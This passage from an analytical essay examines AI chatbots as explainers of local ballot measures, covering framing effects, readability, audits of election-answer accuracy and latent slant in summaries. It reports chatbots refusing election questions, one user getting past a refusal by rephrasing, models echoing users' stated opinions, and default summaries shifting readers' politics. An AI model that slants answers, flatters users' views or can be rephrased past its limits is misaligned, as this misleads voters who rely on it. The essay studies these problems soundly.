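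A second question was about a school levy of $0.61 per $1,000 of assessed value, based on one in Bremerton, Washington. The short version gave the rate, the total and the years, and called it a "capital projects levy". The long version listed roof repairs, computers, a new kitchen, classrooms and fire alarms. About 170 students voted on each of these questions. In the later experiment, 689 students and online workers voted on a $197 tax on each parcel of land. Both versions said the tax would preserve emergency services, but only one added that it would prevent fire station closures and firefighter layoffs.

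The shares below are approximate and follow from the published model estimates.

| Question | Version | Yes | No | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste fee | Purpose left out | 27% | 44% | 29% |
| Waste fee | Purpose stated | 57% | 28% | 15% |
| School levy | Projects left out | 22% | 12% | 66% |
| School levy | Projects listed | 61% | 14% | 25% |
| Emergency services tax | Fewer details | 29% | 35% | 36% |
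| Emergency services tax | More details | 50% | 29% | 21% |

These differences are very large for a line or two of text, and much larger than those in the experiments on minority rights. They would almost certainly be smaller in a real election. Students rarely own homes, the taxes were imaginary, and abstaining took no more effort than voting. Real voters also learn things that aren't in the text. The emergency services question came from a fire district in East Contra Costa County, California, where the actual ballot text included even stronger warnings of layoffs and station closures. The measure still failed, with 43.8% of the vote.

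Still, the pattern makes sense, because someone who reads only the cost of a tax has a reason to vote No and none to vote Yes. Telling her what the money is for is fair and useful, but it also helps the Yes side. In these experiments, a sentence about what the money was for was what moved people towards Yes. This makes it more worrying that a model can fill gaps in a county's legal notice with a plausible guess about the tax's purpose.

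### Easy words and Yes votes

Easier wording may win votes even when it adds no information. Shulman and colleagues base this idea on research showing that easy-to-read text feels pleasant, and that people tend to attribute the feeling to whatever they are reading about. A voter with no other basis for a decision could mistake that feeling for a sign that the policy is good.

In one study, 120 registered Ohio voters voted in a laboratory on 40 real but little-known measures from other states. A second group of 120 voted on 24 more in the summer of 2018, before the elections on those measures. Afterwards, participants reread the measures and rated how easy they were to understand. Researchers also scored each measure's difficulty by how common its words were in a huge collection of English fiction. Participants found measures with more common words easier to understand, and the measures they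 found easier got more support.

The laboratory votes also matched the real results for 55 of the 64 measures, or 86%. That is only somewhat better than predicting that every measure would pass, which would have been right 77% of the time, since 49 of the 64 passed.

Because these were real measures, the ones with easy words also differed in other ways, such as being more familiar and interesting to voters. Shulman and colleagues adjusted for these differences and still found the effect, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out others. In the second study, easier wording was even associated with less support after they accounted for how easy the text felt, which is hard to explain. Ease of reading probably increases support for a measure slightly.

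Even a small effect of readability on support would matter for AI explainers, because language models are very good at turning legal text into plain English. If easier reading alone raises support, even an accurate explainer could slightly favour Yes on an obscure levy. However, the studies tested official ballot wording, not explanations of it, and an explainer can make the case against a measure just as readable.

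### How hard ballot measures are to read

Official ballot wording is usually hard to read. Each year Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, estimates how many years of schooling a reader would need to understand the titles of statewide measures. *2025 statewide ballot measures written at the highest reading level* gives an average of 21 years, equivalent to a doctorate, for that year's 30 measures. This was up from 16 in 2024 and the highest since Ballotpedia's records began in 2017. Scores ranged from 8 for a New York measure about a sports complex in the Adirondacks to 39 for a Louisiana tax amendment.

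Ballotpedia reported that the 164 statewide ballot measures of 2026 averaged a graduate-school reading level (*The Average 2026 Ballot Measure Is Written at a Graduate-School Reading Level*, 2026). Colorado's were the hardest to read, at a 33rd-grade level (Alvarez, *Colorado's ballot questions require a 33rd-grade reading level. Seriously*, 2026).

No school has a 33rd grade, and the number shows how crude the formula is. The Flesch-Kincaid grade level depends on only two averages:

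grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Suppose a ballot title is a single 100-word sentence averaging 1.6 syllables per word. Its Flesch-Kincaid grade level is 39 + 18.9 − 15.6, or about 42. If the county's lawyers split it into five 20-word sentences and change almost nothing else, the grade level falls to about 11. The new title is easier to read, but the 31-grade drop greatly overstates the improvement.

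The Flesch-Kincaid formula can't measure whether a text contains what readers need. In the school levy experiment, far fewer people abstained on the version that listed the projects, even though it scored as harder to read (16.7) than the vague one (11.9). When Shulman and colleagues used Flesch-Kincaid grades instead of their count of common words, the grades did not predict votes.

Ballotpedia's averages leave out local measures. Among the measures those experiments used as models, the title of Kearney's waste fee had a reading grade level of 6, Bremerton's school levy 12, and the Contra Costa fire tax about 30. Three measures are too few for a reliable average, but they suggest that some local titles are readable and others are as hard to read as any in Colorado.

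The Center for Civic Design, which tests ballots and voting materials with voters, prefers not to turn reading scores into legal limits. Its *What we know about writing ballot questions that give voters confidence* reports that writers can easily game the scores without making a text clearer, and that some questions need words like "constitution" or "infrastructure". It recommends saying what a vote for and a vote against would each do. Colorado may soon set such a limit, since an initiative to require eighth-grade wording qualified for its November 2026 ballot (Paul, 2026, *Colorado voters will decide if ballot measures should be written…*).

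A more basic limit of plain language is that a clear description can still leave out what voters need to decide. In 2022, two of the center's researchers tested a description of a California sports betting measure on 36 people at eight places around the San Francisco Bay Area. Johnson (2023) recalls in *Explaining ballot questions in plain language* that the draft had short, active sentences and no legal jargon, but that readers frowned as they went on. The sentences were clear but covered things that didn't help readers with the question, and readers needed relevant context for the choice. The test was small and informal, but the finding is easy to believe. An AI explainer can likewise describe clearly what a levy is without mentioning that the proposed one replaces a levy that is about to expire.

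### Voters who skip the question or vote No

Perhaps wording and information don't matter very much, because confused voters can safely leave the question blank or vote No to keep things as they are. If most people with weak opinions do one or the other, a clever title or a faulty explainer will change few votes.

There is decent evidence that people skip difficult questions. Shauna Reilly and Sean Richey compared reading scores with roll-off, the share of people who cast a ballot but leave a given question blank, for 1,211 statewide measures from 1997 to 2007. Harder wording went with more roll-off. According to Ballotpedia's *Ballot measure readability scores, 2026* (2026), only whether the measure was on a primary or a special election ballot had a stronger influence. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Are Your State's Ballots Difficult to Understand?* (2011) reports that no state's ballot measures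 averaged as low as the eighth grade, the typical American reading level.

It's less clear who skips the questions. Good Authority points out that Reilly and Richey's data can't show that people with less education are the ones who give up. Some voters also leave questions blank for reasons unrelated to difficult wording. In some states, voters can choose all of one party's candidates by marking a single box. Thornburg, Davis and Buell (2020), in *Understanding Nonpartisan Roll-off Among Straight Party Voters*, found that some people who do this don't realise they still have to answer the ballot questions, while others decide they have done enough.

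Tiredness also affects how people vote on ballot questions. Augenblick and Nicholson (2016), in *Ballot Position, Choice Fatigue, and Voter Behaviour*, compared votes on the same statewide contests, which appear further down the ballot in places with more local contests. Voters who had already made more decisions were more likely to abstain or choose the status quo. Without this fatigue, they estimate, abstentions would fall by 8%, and 6% of the propositions they studied would have passed instead of failing.

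In San Diego County between 1992 and 2006, moving a proposition ten places down the ballot raised the No vote by about 1.3 percentage points and the share of blanks by 0.7 points. The library levy passed by 4,080 votes to 3,920. With the same shift, 104 of its Yes votes would become No votes and 56 would become blanks, and it would fail by 3,920 to 4,024. This is a realistic risk because local questions often come near the end of a long ballot, though a levy with its own special election would avoid it.

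Proposition 7 offers a rough measure of the defensive No. Among voters who favoured more renewable power, 35.7% voted against the proposition. Among those who did not, only 12.5% voted for it. Random mistakes should have produced similar figures, so it looks as though many supporters of renewable power were unsure about the proposition and voted No to be safe. Burnett and colleagues concede that Proposition 7 may instead have been a poor way to promote renewable power and that some of those supporters knew it.

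Voters confused by a ballot question can leave it blank or cautiously vote No, which limits the effect of a confusing text. But an explainer is meant to remove that confusion, so a convincing one could still win these votes. In the school levy experiment, two-thirds of people abstained on the vague version and only a quarter on the detailed one, and nearly all the difference went to Yes. Switching from a blank to Yes changes the margin by one vote, and switching from No to Yes changes it by two.

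This also means the effects of explainers might not cancel out. If uncertainty favours No, explanations that reduce it will tend to favour Yes, whether or not they are correct. Some of that shift would be welcome, since it would help a voter who wants a better library but votes No only because she can't follow the ballot title. But a confidently worded explainer with the wrong figures would persuade her just as easily. And one that left her more confused, or emphasised what nobody knows about the library's budget, could strengthen her instinct to vote No.

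The reply is stronger as a point about reach, since AI explainers can only influence voters who read them. Someone who skips a question out of boredom on the last page of the ballot was probably never going to look it up, and people with little political knowledge are already the least likely to open an official voter guide. Voters who do read an explainer are presumably more interested than average, which may make them better at spotting a mistake. But if no reporter has covered a levy, being interested isn't enough for them to know the tax rate.

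## How accurate AI answers to voters' questions are

AI explainers do contain errors, as the argument's fourth premise assumes, but it's hard to say how many. Published failure rates for AI answers about elections in 2026 range from 0% to 90%, largely because researchers count different things as failures. The researchers asked mostly about voting procedure, such as deadlines and ID rules. There seems to be no published test of AI answers about a town's or county's ballot measure.

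### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the invented county's current library levy of $0.18 per $1,000 of assessed value expires this year, and the new $0.25 levy would replace it. A resident with a $300,000 home asks a chatbot what the new levy would cost her.

A false answer might say $750 a year, ten times the real cost of $75. An outdated answer might say $54, the amount she pays under the old levy. An incomplete answer might correctly say $75 but leave out that the old levy is ending. She then couldn't work out how her vote would affect her tax bill, which would rise by $21 if the new levy passed and fall by $54 if it failed. The chatbot might also refuse to discuss ballot measures at all. An answer that avoids all four failures can still lean to one side.

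A refusal is the easiest of these to notice. The resident knows she has learned nothing and can phone the county clerk. But $54 looks as believable as $75, and she can't tell from the incomplete answer that something is missing.

Refusals used to be more common. Google's Gemini rarely answered questions about elections around the time of Germany's 2025 vote, according to the Reuters Institute's *Grok's responses to questions on the German elections were mostly accurate*. Now users may get past a refusal by rephrasing the question. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a Georgia voter, Chris Johnson, who asked ChatGPT which candidate in the state primary was the most libertarian. It resisted at first, but suggested Brad Raffensperger after Johnson told it to go by voting history. Johnson said he wasn't sure everything was correct.

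### Questions about how to vote

De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit, carried out the most detailed audit of 2026. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether voters need ID, and five leading questions built around false or disputed claims. In June they put these questions to six models in English and Spanish, with web search switched on, for a total of 2,400 answers. They compiled a full correct answer to each ordinary question, mainly from official sources. A language model then looked for possible problems in the six models' answers, and seven analysts decided the grades.

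In English, 71% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. Another 16% were incomplete or unclear, 6% were outdated and 6% were false, so few, if any, were refusals. Under the grading rules, an incomplete answer had the main point right but could still lead a voter to miss a deadline or have her ballot rejected.

The models differed a lot:

| Model | Accurate and complete, English | Accurate and complete, Spanish |
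|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | under 64% |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 64% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

Each percentage is based on only 150 answers, so chance could easily move most of these figures by seven or eight points either way. The bottom four models are therefore too close to rank in English, but the gap between them and the top two is real.

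Many of the errors involved rules that had recently changed. Five of the six models gave the deadline for Arizona voters to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot as five business days after the election. That was the old deadline; in 2026 voters have five calendar days. Muse Spark twice gave the date of the general election as 4 November instead of 3 November.

Arizona and Ohio both had low scores, apparently for different reasons. In Arizona, no model got more than 70% of its answers right, and the best and worst were only 23 points apart. In Ohio, scores ranged from 30% to 83%. De la Fuente and colleagues think Arizona's current rules were hard to find online, whereas Ohio's were complicated, so stronger models handled them better than weaker ones. The Arizona pattern is more worrying for a library levy, because a better model might make sense of complicated rules but still couldn't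 report a tax rate it couldn't find. Several chatbots might then give residents the same wrong figure.

How specifically a voter asks also matters. Utah asks people who vote by mail to write four digits of an ID number on the ballot envelope, but officials can still count a ballot without them by checking the signature. Of 12 answers to a question about this rule, 10 mentioned the signature check. Of 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only nine mentioned the four digits, and only four of those explained the signature check. Similarly, a resident who asks "Does the new library levy replace an old one?" probably has a better chance of finding out than one who asks what the levy would do.

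The models did much better on the leading questions. They refuted the false or misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%. A language model graded these answers, and analysts checked 5% of them by hand.

The high refutation rate is probably due largely to journalists and fact-checkers, who have spent years debunking claims about the 2020 election. Models had more trouble with claims that were vaguer or less thoroughly covered. On one question about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina, five of the six models failed to refute the claim. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to little-known or very local claims. For example, a chatbot will find no fact-check of a rumour that the local library has a million dollars in reserves.

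### The gap between English and Spanish

In Spanish, 55% of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete, compared with 71% in English. Missing information accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Outdated and false answers were also more common in Spanish, at 18% compared with 12% in English.

The models gave a complete and accurate answer only 42% of the time when asked in Spanish whether people can vote by mail in a particular state, compared with 77% in English. In Spanish, they sometimes translated too literally and confused polling places with county election offices. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so the difference wasn't due to shorter answers.

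This may be partly because the model didn't always search. Some answers to ordinary questions cited no sources, which probably means the model hadn't looked anything up. Overall, about a third of these answers were complete, but fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish were.

The gap could well be wider for a local measure. State election offices often publish voting instructions in Spanish, but a small county may post its levy resolution only in English. The model would then have to find the resolution, interpret it and translate terms like "assessed value". But a Spanish-speaking resident who can't read the resolution has more to gain from an imperfect explanation than someone who can.

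### Do chatbots send voters to the official source?

A mistake does less harm if the voter then checks the answer. States United therefore recorded how often ChatGPT and Google's AI summaries mentioned the state's official election website, as well as whether their answers were correct. Its researchers used the consumer products that voters see, and collected 497 answers in autumn 2025 and another 402 in January and February 2026.

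Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a factual error fell from 8.2% to zero for ChatGPT and from 6.9% to zero for Google. These results slightly overstate the improvement, because Google's switch to showing only links left at least 79 of the 402 second-round answers with no text that could get a deadline wrong. Even if the other 323 answers had all been normal text, finding no errors in them would be compatible with a true error rate of about 1%. But ChatGPT kept writing full answers and its errors disappeared too, so Google's change doesn't fully explain the improvement.

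ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 39.4% of its answers. Google's summaries did so in 55.6%, until the links-only format reduced this to zero. Those lists could still include links to the sites, but no text identified which link was official.

The exception was a question about the nearest polling place, where ChatGPT mentioned the official site in 88.2% of its answers, compared with 33.6% for all the other questions. States United attributes this to the chatbot not knowing the voter's address, so it has to send her to the state's lookup tool. Chatbots seem to refer people elsewhere mainly when they can't produce an answer themselves. A chatbot can nearly always produce some answer about the levy, so it may not send the resident to the county's resolution.

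ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor. Thania Sanchez, who leads research at States United, said in CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* that an answer might name the Republican and the Democrat but no third-party candidates, so the voter thinks only two people are running. An explainer about a levy could similarly leave out an option, such as the county putting a smaller levy on the ballot next year.

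### Why failure rates run from 0% to 90%

The 90% figure comes from *Introducing NewsBench*, by Forum AI, a startup that evaluates AI systems. Forum AI put 3,136 questions on politics, foreign affairs, health and other news topics to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It reports that an answer about the midterm elections had a 90% chance of being materially flawed. Forum AI counted an answer as flawed if it had a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled news outlet, so an answer with every fact right could fail because of one link to China's *Global Times*.

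Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the election answers had at least one factual error. At least another 54% failed only for their lean or their sources, so treating the 90% overall failure rate as an error rate overstates factual errors by a factor of about two and a half.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, also defined failure broadly in its test of chatbots. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Larry Norden, one of the people behind the test. The researchers posed as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories. Every chatbot disputed every theory, even under repeated questioning, but half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and about a third had a factual error. Norden said that many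 of the broken links went to government pages that the current administration had taken down, a problem the chatbots did not cause.

Counting only false statements narrows the range a lot. The rate is zero for States United, 6% for de la Fuente and colleagues (12% if outdated answers are included), about a third for the Brennan Center and 36% for Forum AI. The kind of question probably explains much of the remaining difference. "When is the primary election in Michigan?" needs only one date, while an answer about the economy and the midterms might contain 20 separate facts. If a model gets each fact right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a one-fact answer has an error 2% of the time, but a 20-fact answer has at least one error 1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33% of the time.

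An answer about the levy might contain five or six facts, such as its rate, length, total and purpose. If each fact had a 98% chance of being correct, about one answer in ten would contain a mistake. But the 98% is an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower for a levy with little written about it.

Grading adds more uncertainty because Forum AI used AI judges, which agreed with its experts' consensus 86% of the time. If a judge wrongly failed a good answer 14% of the time on each of the three tests, independently, 36% of perfect answers would fail at least one. The real effect is probably smaller, since judges also wrongly pass some bad answers, but it's a good reason not to treat the 90% as exact. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review the underlying data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*.

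De la Fuente and colleagues ran each question only once, so they can't tell whether a model always gets a question wrong or did so by chance. They tested five of the models through developer access, which may also have affected the scores, and the results may not fully reflect the election information that outside partners supply to some chatbots. But Meta's chatbot, the only one they tested in its consumer version, had the lowest score in the table, which suggests that developer access doesn't fully explain the poor scores.

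The same two models did best in two of the audits, even though the audits used different questions and graders. In Forum AI's test, ChatGPT made a factual error in about 9% of all its answers, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 41% and Grok in 43%. De la Fuente and colleagues also ranked ChatGPT's model first and Gemini second, with Claude's and Grok's well behind and almost level. This agreement makes it more likely that the differences are real, and that a resident's choice of chatbot affects whether she gets the right answer.

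Each audit is good evidence on a fairly narrow point. De la Fuente and colleagues show how models handle complicated voting rules, but they chose their states partly for recent changes and controversies, so models would probably score higher on a typical state. States United shows that popular products can get basic voting facts right without pointing voters to the official source. Forum AI's results are more useful for news questions than for voting procedure, and its separate error rates are more informative than its combined one.

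### What has improved since 2024

Early chatbots were much worse. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes a test that the AI Democracy Projects ran in January 2024. More than 40 election officials and other experts put 26 questions to five models and rated the 130 answers. A majority of the raters judged 51% of the answers inaccurate, 40% harmful and 39% incomplete.

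All five models gave inaccurate answers about how to register in Nevada. Four of them left out that voters can register on election day and said that registration would close weeks earlier. Nevada's secretary of state, Francisco Aguilar, said that someone who believed this answer close to the election would never have voted.

Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had used developer access to its Llama 2 model instead of its consumer chatbot. That was a fair objection to judging Meta's own chatbot by the results, but other companies were building public chatbots on Llama 2. In *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit*, Jang, McGregor and Neill (2026) collected answers from ChatGPT-4o mini less than two weeks before the 2024 election and concluded that it largely failed to give users accurate and reliable information.

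The 2024 and 2026 audits used different questions and graders, so their error rates of 51% and 12% aren't directly comparable. But the grading alone is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Web search is probably a major reason for it. In 2024, Anthropic said that it didn't train its model often enough to provide up-to-date information about specific elections. A model that searches can read this year's rules, and the poor record of answers without citations suggests how much this helps.

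Good search results can make chatbots accurate even about very recent events. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a February 2026 test of six chatbots on questions about same-day BBC News stories. The best three answered between 93.7% and 95.6% correctly. But the questions were multiple-choice, and the best systems scored 11 to 13 percentage points lower when they had to produce their own answers, as they must for a voter. Most of the errors came from failing to find the right information, and BBC stories are much easier to find than a county's legal notice.

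Search engines, the usual alternative to chatbots, can also fail voters. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists tested both on false foreign narratives and found that search engines failed to challenge the narratives more often than chatbots did. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Yamil Velez, the Columbia political scientist, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a year earlier he would have recommended an internet search over AI tools, but that the tools are becoming more accurate.

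### What is known about local questions

Only two of the ordinary questions that de la Fuente and colleagues list in English name a place smaller than a state, and none is about what a ballot measure would do. The two local questions are about where to vote in Oriental, North Carolina, and in Harris County, Texas. States United asked about registration, dates, voting methods, statewide candidates and how officials count results. Ash, Galletta and Opocher studied statewide ballot measures in *BallotBot*, but they tested what users had learned instead of checking the chatbot's answers.

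The closest thing to a local test is *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025). It has 14,782 questions about 526 US counties, based on census data, local Reddit forums and local news stories. Some of the questions are about local government. The best of 13 models got 56.8% of the non-numerical questions right. On questions with a numerical answer, the best score was 15.5%, even though anything within 2% of the true figure counted as correct.

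Searching the web didn't reliably improve accuracy. GPT-4.1's score on non-numerical questions fell from 47.0% to 35.6% when it could search. In Gao and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5% to 56.8% with search, a gain of 4.3 points. They report the gain as 13.6 points, but this seems to be a mistake, because that figure matches a comparison with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

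Chatbots today probably answer questions about a levy more accurately than these scores suggest. The models tested are older than the ones in the 2026 audits, and many of the numerical questions were about statistics such as a county's median household income, which a model has to get from its training data or a database. The levy's rate is printed in the county's notice. If the chatbot finds the notice, it only has to copy the number and do simple multiplication.

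A resident who asks a chatbot for the tax rate is better off getting no answer than a wrong one. GPT-4o answered only 39.8% of the numerical questions, while the newer GPT-4.1 answered all of them, yet both had an accuracy of 6.2%. If that accuracy is a share of all the questions, GPT-4.1 gave many more wrong numbers than GPT-4o and no more right ones.

Even when a model has the right document, the document may be unclear. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models using short passages on parties' positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections, and then altered the passages. In the German test, the models averaged 97% with clear evidence. The average fell to 86% when the researchers removed the relevant passage, 85% when they made it vague and 80% when they added a contradictory one. Placing the relevant passage among irrelevant ones made almost no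 difference.

These scores combine accuracy, impartiality and suitable caution, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers were false. Models scored lowest on caution because they often sounded surer than the evidence allowed. National parties are much better documented than a library levy, and vague and contradictory documents are common in local politics. A county might state in its notice only that the money is for "library purposes", while the library promises longer opening hours on its website and an opponent claims in a leaflet that all the money will go on salaries.

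A proper test of AI answers about local measures wouldn't cost much. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, the average answer cost between $0.017 and $0.175, depending on the model. Asking five models five questions about each of 200 local measures, with each question asked three times, would produce 15,000 answers for at most about $2,600. The expensive part would be paying people to read 200 sets of local documents and write down the correct answers.

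## How an accurate summary can still lean to one side

An AI explainer could pass every check in an accuracy audit and still push readers towards Yes or No on the library levy through latent slant, a lean in the model's default wording, selection or emphasis that nobody asked for. The most relevant experiment found that latent slant had a small effect on readers' opinions. Nobody seems to have measured it on a local ballot question.

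### What counts as latent slant

A chatbot that gives the levy's cost as $750 a year has made a factual error, though the error also pushes a resident towards No. If she asks for the best case against the levy, she wants a one-sided answer. A campaign group could also instruct a chatbot to persuade voters, in which case the slant is deliberate even if she doesn't know about the instruction.

Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. Suppose a voter writes, "I think this levy is a waste of money. What would it do?" The answer may dwell on the cost because of her first sentence. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) separates prompts like this, which reveal an opinion but ask only for general information, from prompts that tell the model which side to take.

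Latent slant is the lean that remains in a model's answer when a resident asks a neutral question and nobody has told the model to persuade her. It pushes everyone who asks in the same direction, whereas a chatbot that agrees with everyone pushes some residents towards Yes and others towards No, mostly confirming what they already thought.

An accurate summary can lean to one side without anyone intending it. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) explains that leanings in a model's training text can carry over into how it tells a story. Libraries and their supporters presumably write much of what is published about library levies, so a model could learn to describe these levies favorably.

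Slanted answers can be hard to tell from incomplete ones. An incomplete answer leaves out a fact that voters need, such as the old levy's expiry. An answer is slanted when most of its omissions favour the same side, even if each one is reasonable on its own.

### Two accurate summaries of the library levy

Suppose the invented county's documents contain a few more facts. The expiring levy raises $360,000 a year, which is 60% of the library's $600,000 budget. The library has $300,000 in reserve. Of the county's 20,000 residents, 9,000 have a library card.

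This summary leans Yes:

> The levy would support the county library for the next six years. It would replace a levy that expires this year and provides 60% of the library's budget. About 9,000 residents have a library card. For the owner of a $300,000 home, the cost would rise by $1.75 a month.

This one leans No:

> The levy would raise the library's property tax rate by 39%. Over six years, the owner of a $300,000 home would pay $450. Owners would pay even if they never use the library, and 11,000 of the county's 20,000 residents have no library card. The library has $300,000 in reserve.

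Every statement in both is true. These are the choices that produce the lean:

| Choice | Leaning Yes | Leaning No |
|---|---|---|
| Fact about the library's finances | The old levy's share of the budget | The reserve |
| Opening sentence | What the money supports | The rise in the tax rate |
| Unit of cost | Dollars a month | Dollars over six years |
| Baseline for the homeowner's cost | The current levy | No levy at all |
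| People named | Residents with a card | Owners who don't use the library, and residents without a card |

The selected facts lead readers to different guesses about what would happen if the levy failed. Readers who learn that the library gets 60% of its budget from an expiring tax may think it might close, while those who learn that it has $300,000 in the bank may think it could manage. Neither summary includes the fact that the reserve would replace the old levy's income for ten months, which would help correct both impressions.

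The order of facts in a summary matters most for people who stop reading early. Someone who reads only the first sentence learns either that the levy supports the library or that it raises a tax, depending on which fact comes first.

The two cost figures, $1.75 and $450, describe the same tax, though the second is 257 times the first. Most of the gap arises because $1.75 is for one month and $450 is for six years, or 72 months. The rest arises because $450 counts the full levy, which is $75 a year for this homeowner, while $1.75 counts only the increase over what she pays now, which is $21 a year, so the full levy is about 3.6 times the increase.

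Both baselines are defensible. The old levy ends whatever voters decide, so the full $75 depends on the vote. But a homeowner who wants to know how much her bill will change from this year to next needs the $21 figure. The No summary uses both baselines, each where it makes the tax look bigger. It reports the tax rate as a 39% rise over the old levy, but the homeowner's cost as $450 compared with no levy.

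The library-card figures give the same information, since 9,000 residents with a card means 11,000 without one. Psychologists call this attribute framing. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* describes the basic finding that people judge the same thing differently depending on whether they read its key fact in a positive or a negative form.

A chatbot's default answer would probably be less lopsided than these two. It would probably mix the choices, perhaps opening with what the levy supports and then giving the cost as $75 a year. Some of the leans would offset each other, but the answer could still affect a reader if enough of them favored the same side.

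### How often models change the tone of a text

Researchers can measure part of a model's own contribution by comparing its summary with its source text. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, did this with six models, using 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model labelled each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. On average, the label differed between the two in 26.42% of cases.

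The researchers also tested whether summaries gave too much weight to the beginning of the original text. They split each original into thirds and used software to score how close the summary's meaning was to each third. They counted a summary as biased towards the opening if the first third scored more than 0.05 higher than the middle third, which happened in 10.12% of cases.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), covered only four of the models and had lower averages, 21.86% and 5.94%. The increase comes entirely from the two newer models added later, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-27B. On the interviews, these two changed the tone in more than 40% of cases, while none of the older four did so in more than 27%. So newer models don't necessarily stay closer to their sources, although all six are much weaker than today's leading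 chatbots.

A change of label doesn't always mean that the summary distorts the original. In one review, a customer first praised a Samsung tablet, then complained about its storage and battery and said they were returning it. The labelling model classified the review as neutral and GPT-3.5's summary as negative, which counted as a framing change. But since the customer was returning the tablet, the negative summary arguably reflected the review better than the neutral label did.

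The interviews are closer to local politics than the reviews, because a publisher can give a model the recording of a public meeting. At a typical budget hearing, staff present the proposal first and residents comment afterwards. A model that gives extra weight to the beginning would therefore favour the county's case, even if it had no political leaning.

Asking a model to be neutral may not stop its summaries from leaning to one side. When Alessa and colleagues told one model, Llama-3-8B, to be an unbiased summariser of Amazon reviews, its rate of tone changes went from 14.5% to 15.2%, and its bias towards the opening of the text rose from 7.0% to 22.9%.

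UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes how researchers then tested whether changes of tone affect decisions. Seventy people read either original reviews of products such as headsets and headlamps or AI summaries of those reviews. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the originals. The university reports this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, so people who read the summaries were about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

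That result is much too large to apply to ordinary summaries, because the researchers deliberately picked examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive. In the earlier version, only 1.4% to 2.2% of the Amazon summaries made that switch. More often, the models turned a positive review into a neutral one. The experiment shows that a summary that changes a review's tone this much can change a decision about a headlamp, but such summaries are rare.

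### An experiment with two historical events

The most direct evidence on latent slant comes from Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*. They randomly assigned 1,912 Americans to read one of four versions of two historical summaries. The summaries covered the Seattle General Strike of 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to create ethnic studies departments.

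One group read text from Wikipedia. Another read GPT-4o's default summaries, for which the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. The other two groups read summaries the model wrote after the researchers gave it liberal or conservative survey opinions to adopt. The AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

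| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal frame | 3.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative frame | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries, which nobody had asked to be liberal, had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, and still did so with a simpler instruction. Karell, the senior author, called the effects modest but said they could compound for someone who often uses chatbots for facts.

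The evidence for the default effect is weaker than the headline result suggests. The researchers found no significant effect of the default summaries among liberals, moderates or conservatives when they analyzed each group separately. That alone would not be surprising, because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. But a further analysis found moderate evidence that the effect within each group was zero, which is hard to reconcile with a real effect overall. The experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on the 0.10 figure.

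The effect of the liberal frame is better supported and was similar in all three groups, including conservatives. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025) likewise reports that models with a partisan bias influenced members of the opposite party. The conservative frame had a significant effect only on conservative readers, possibly because the instruction to use it conflicted with GPT-4o's own leanings and produced weaker texts.

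Wikipedia is also not a neutral baseline. If its article on the strike leans slightly conservative, a balanced summary would make readers look more liberal by comparison. The experiment measures the difference between two texts that people might read, which is useful, but it can't show which text is closer to balanced.

Shu and colleagues tested two events and got similar results for both. According to some secondary reports, the effect was stronger for obscure events, which would matter for a little-known levy, but the paper contains no such finding.

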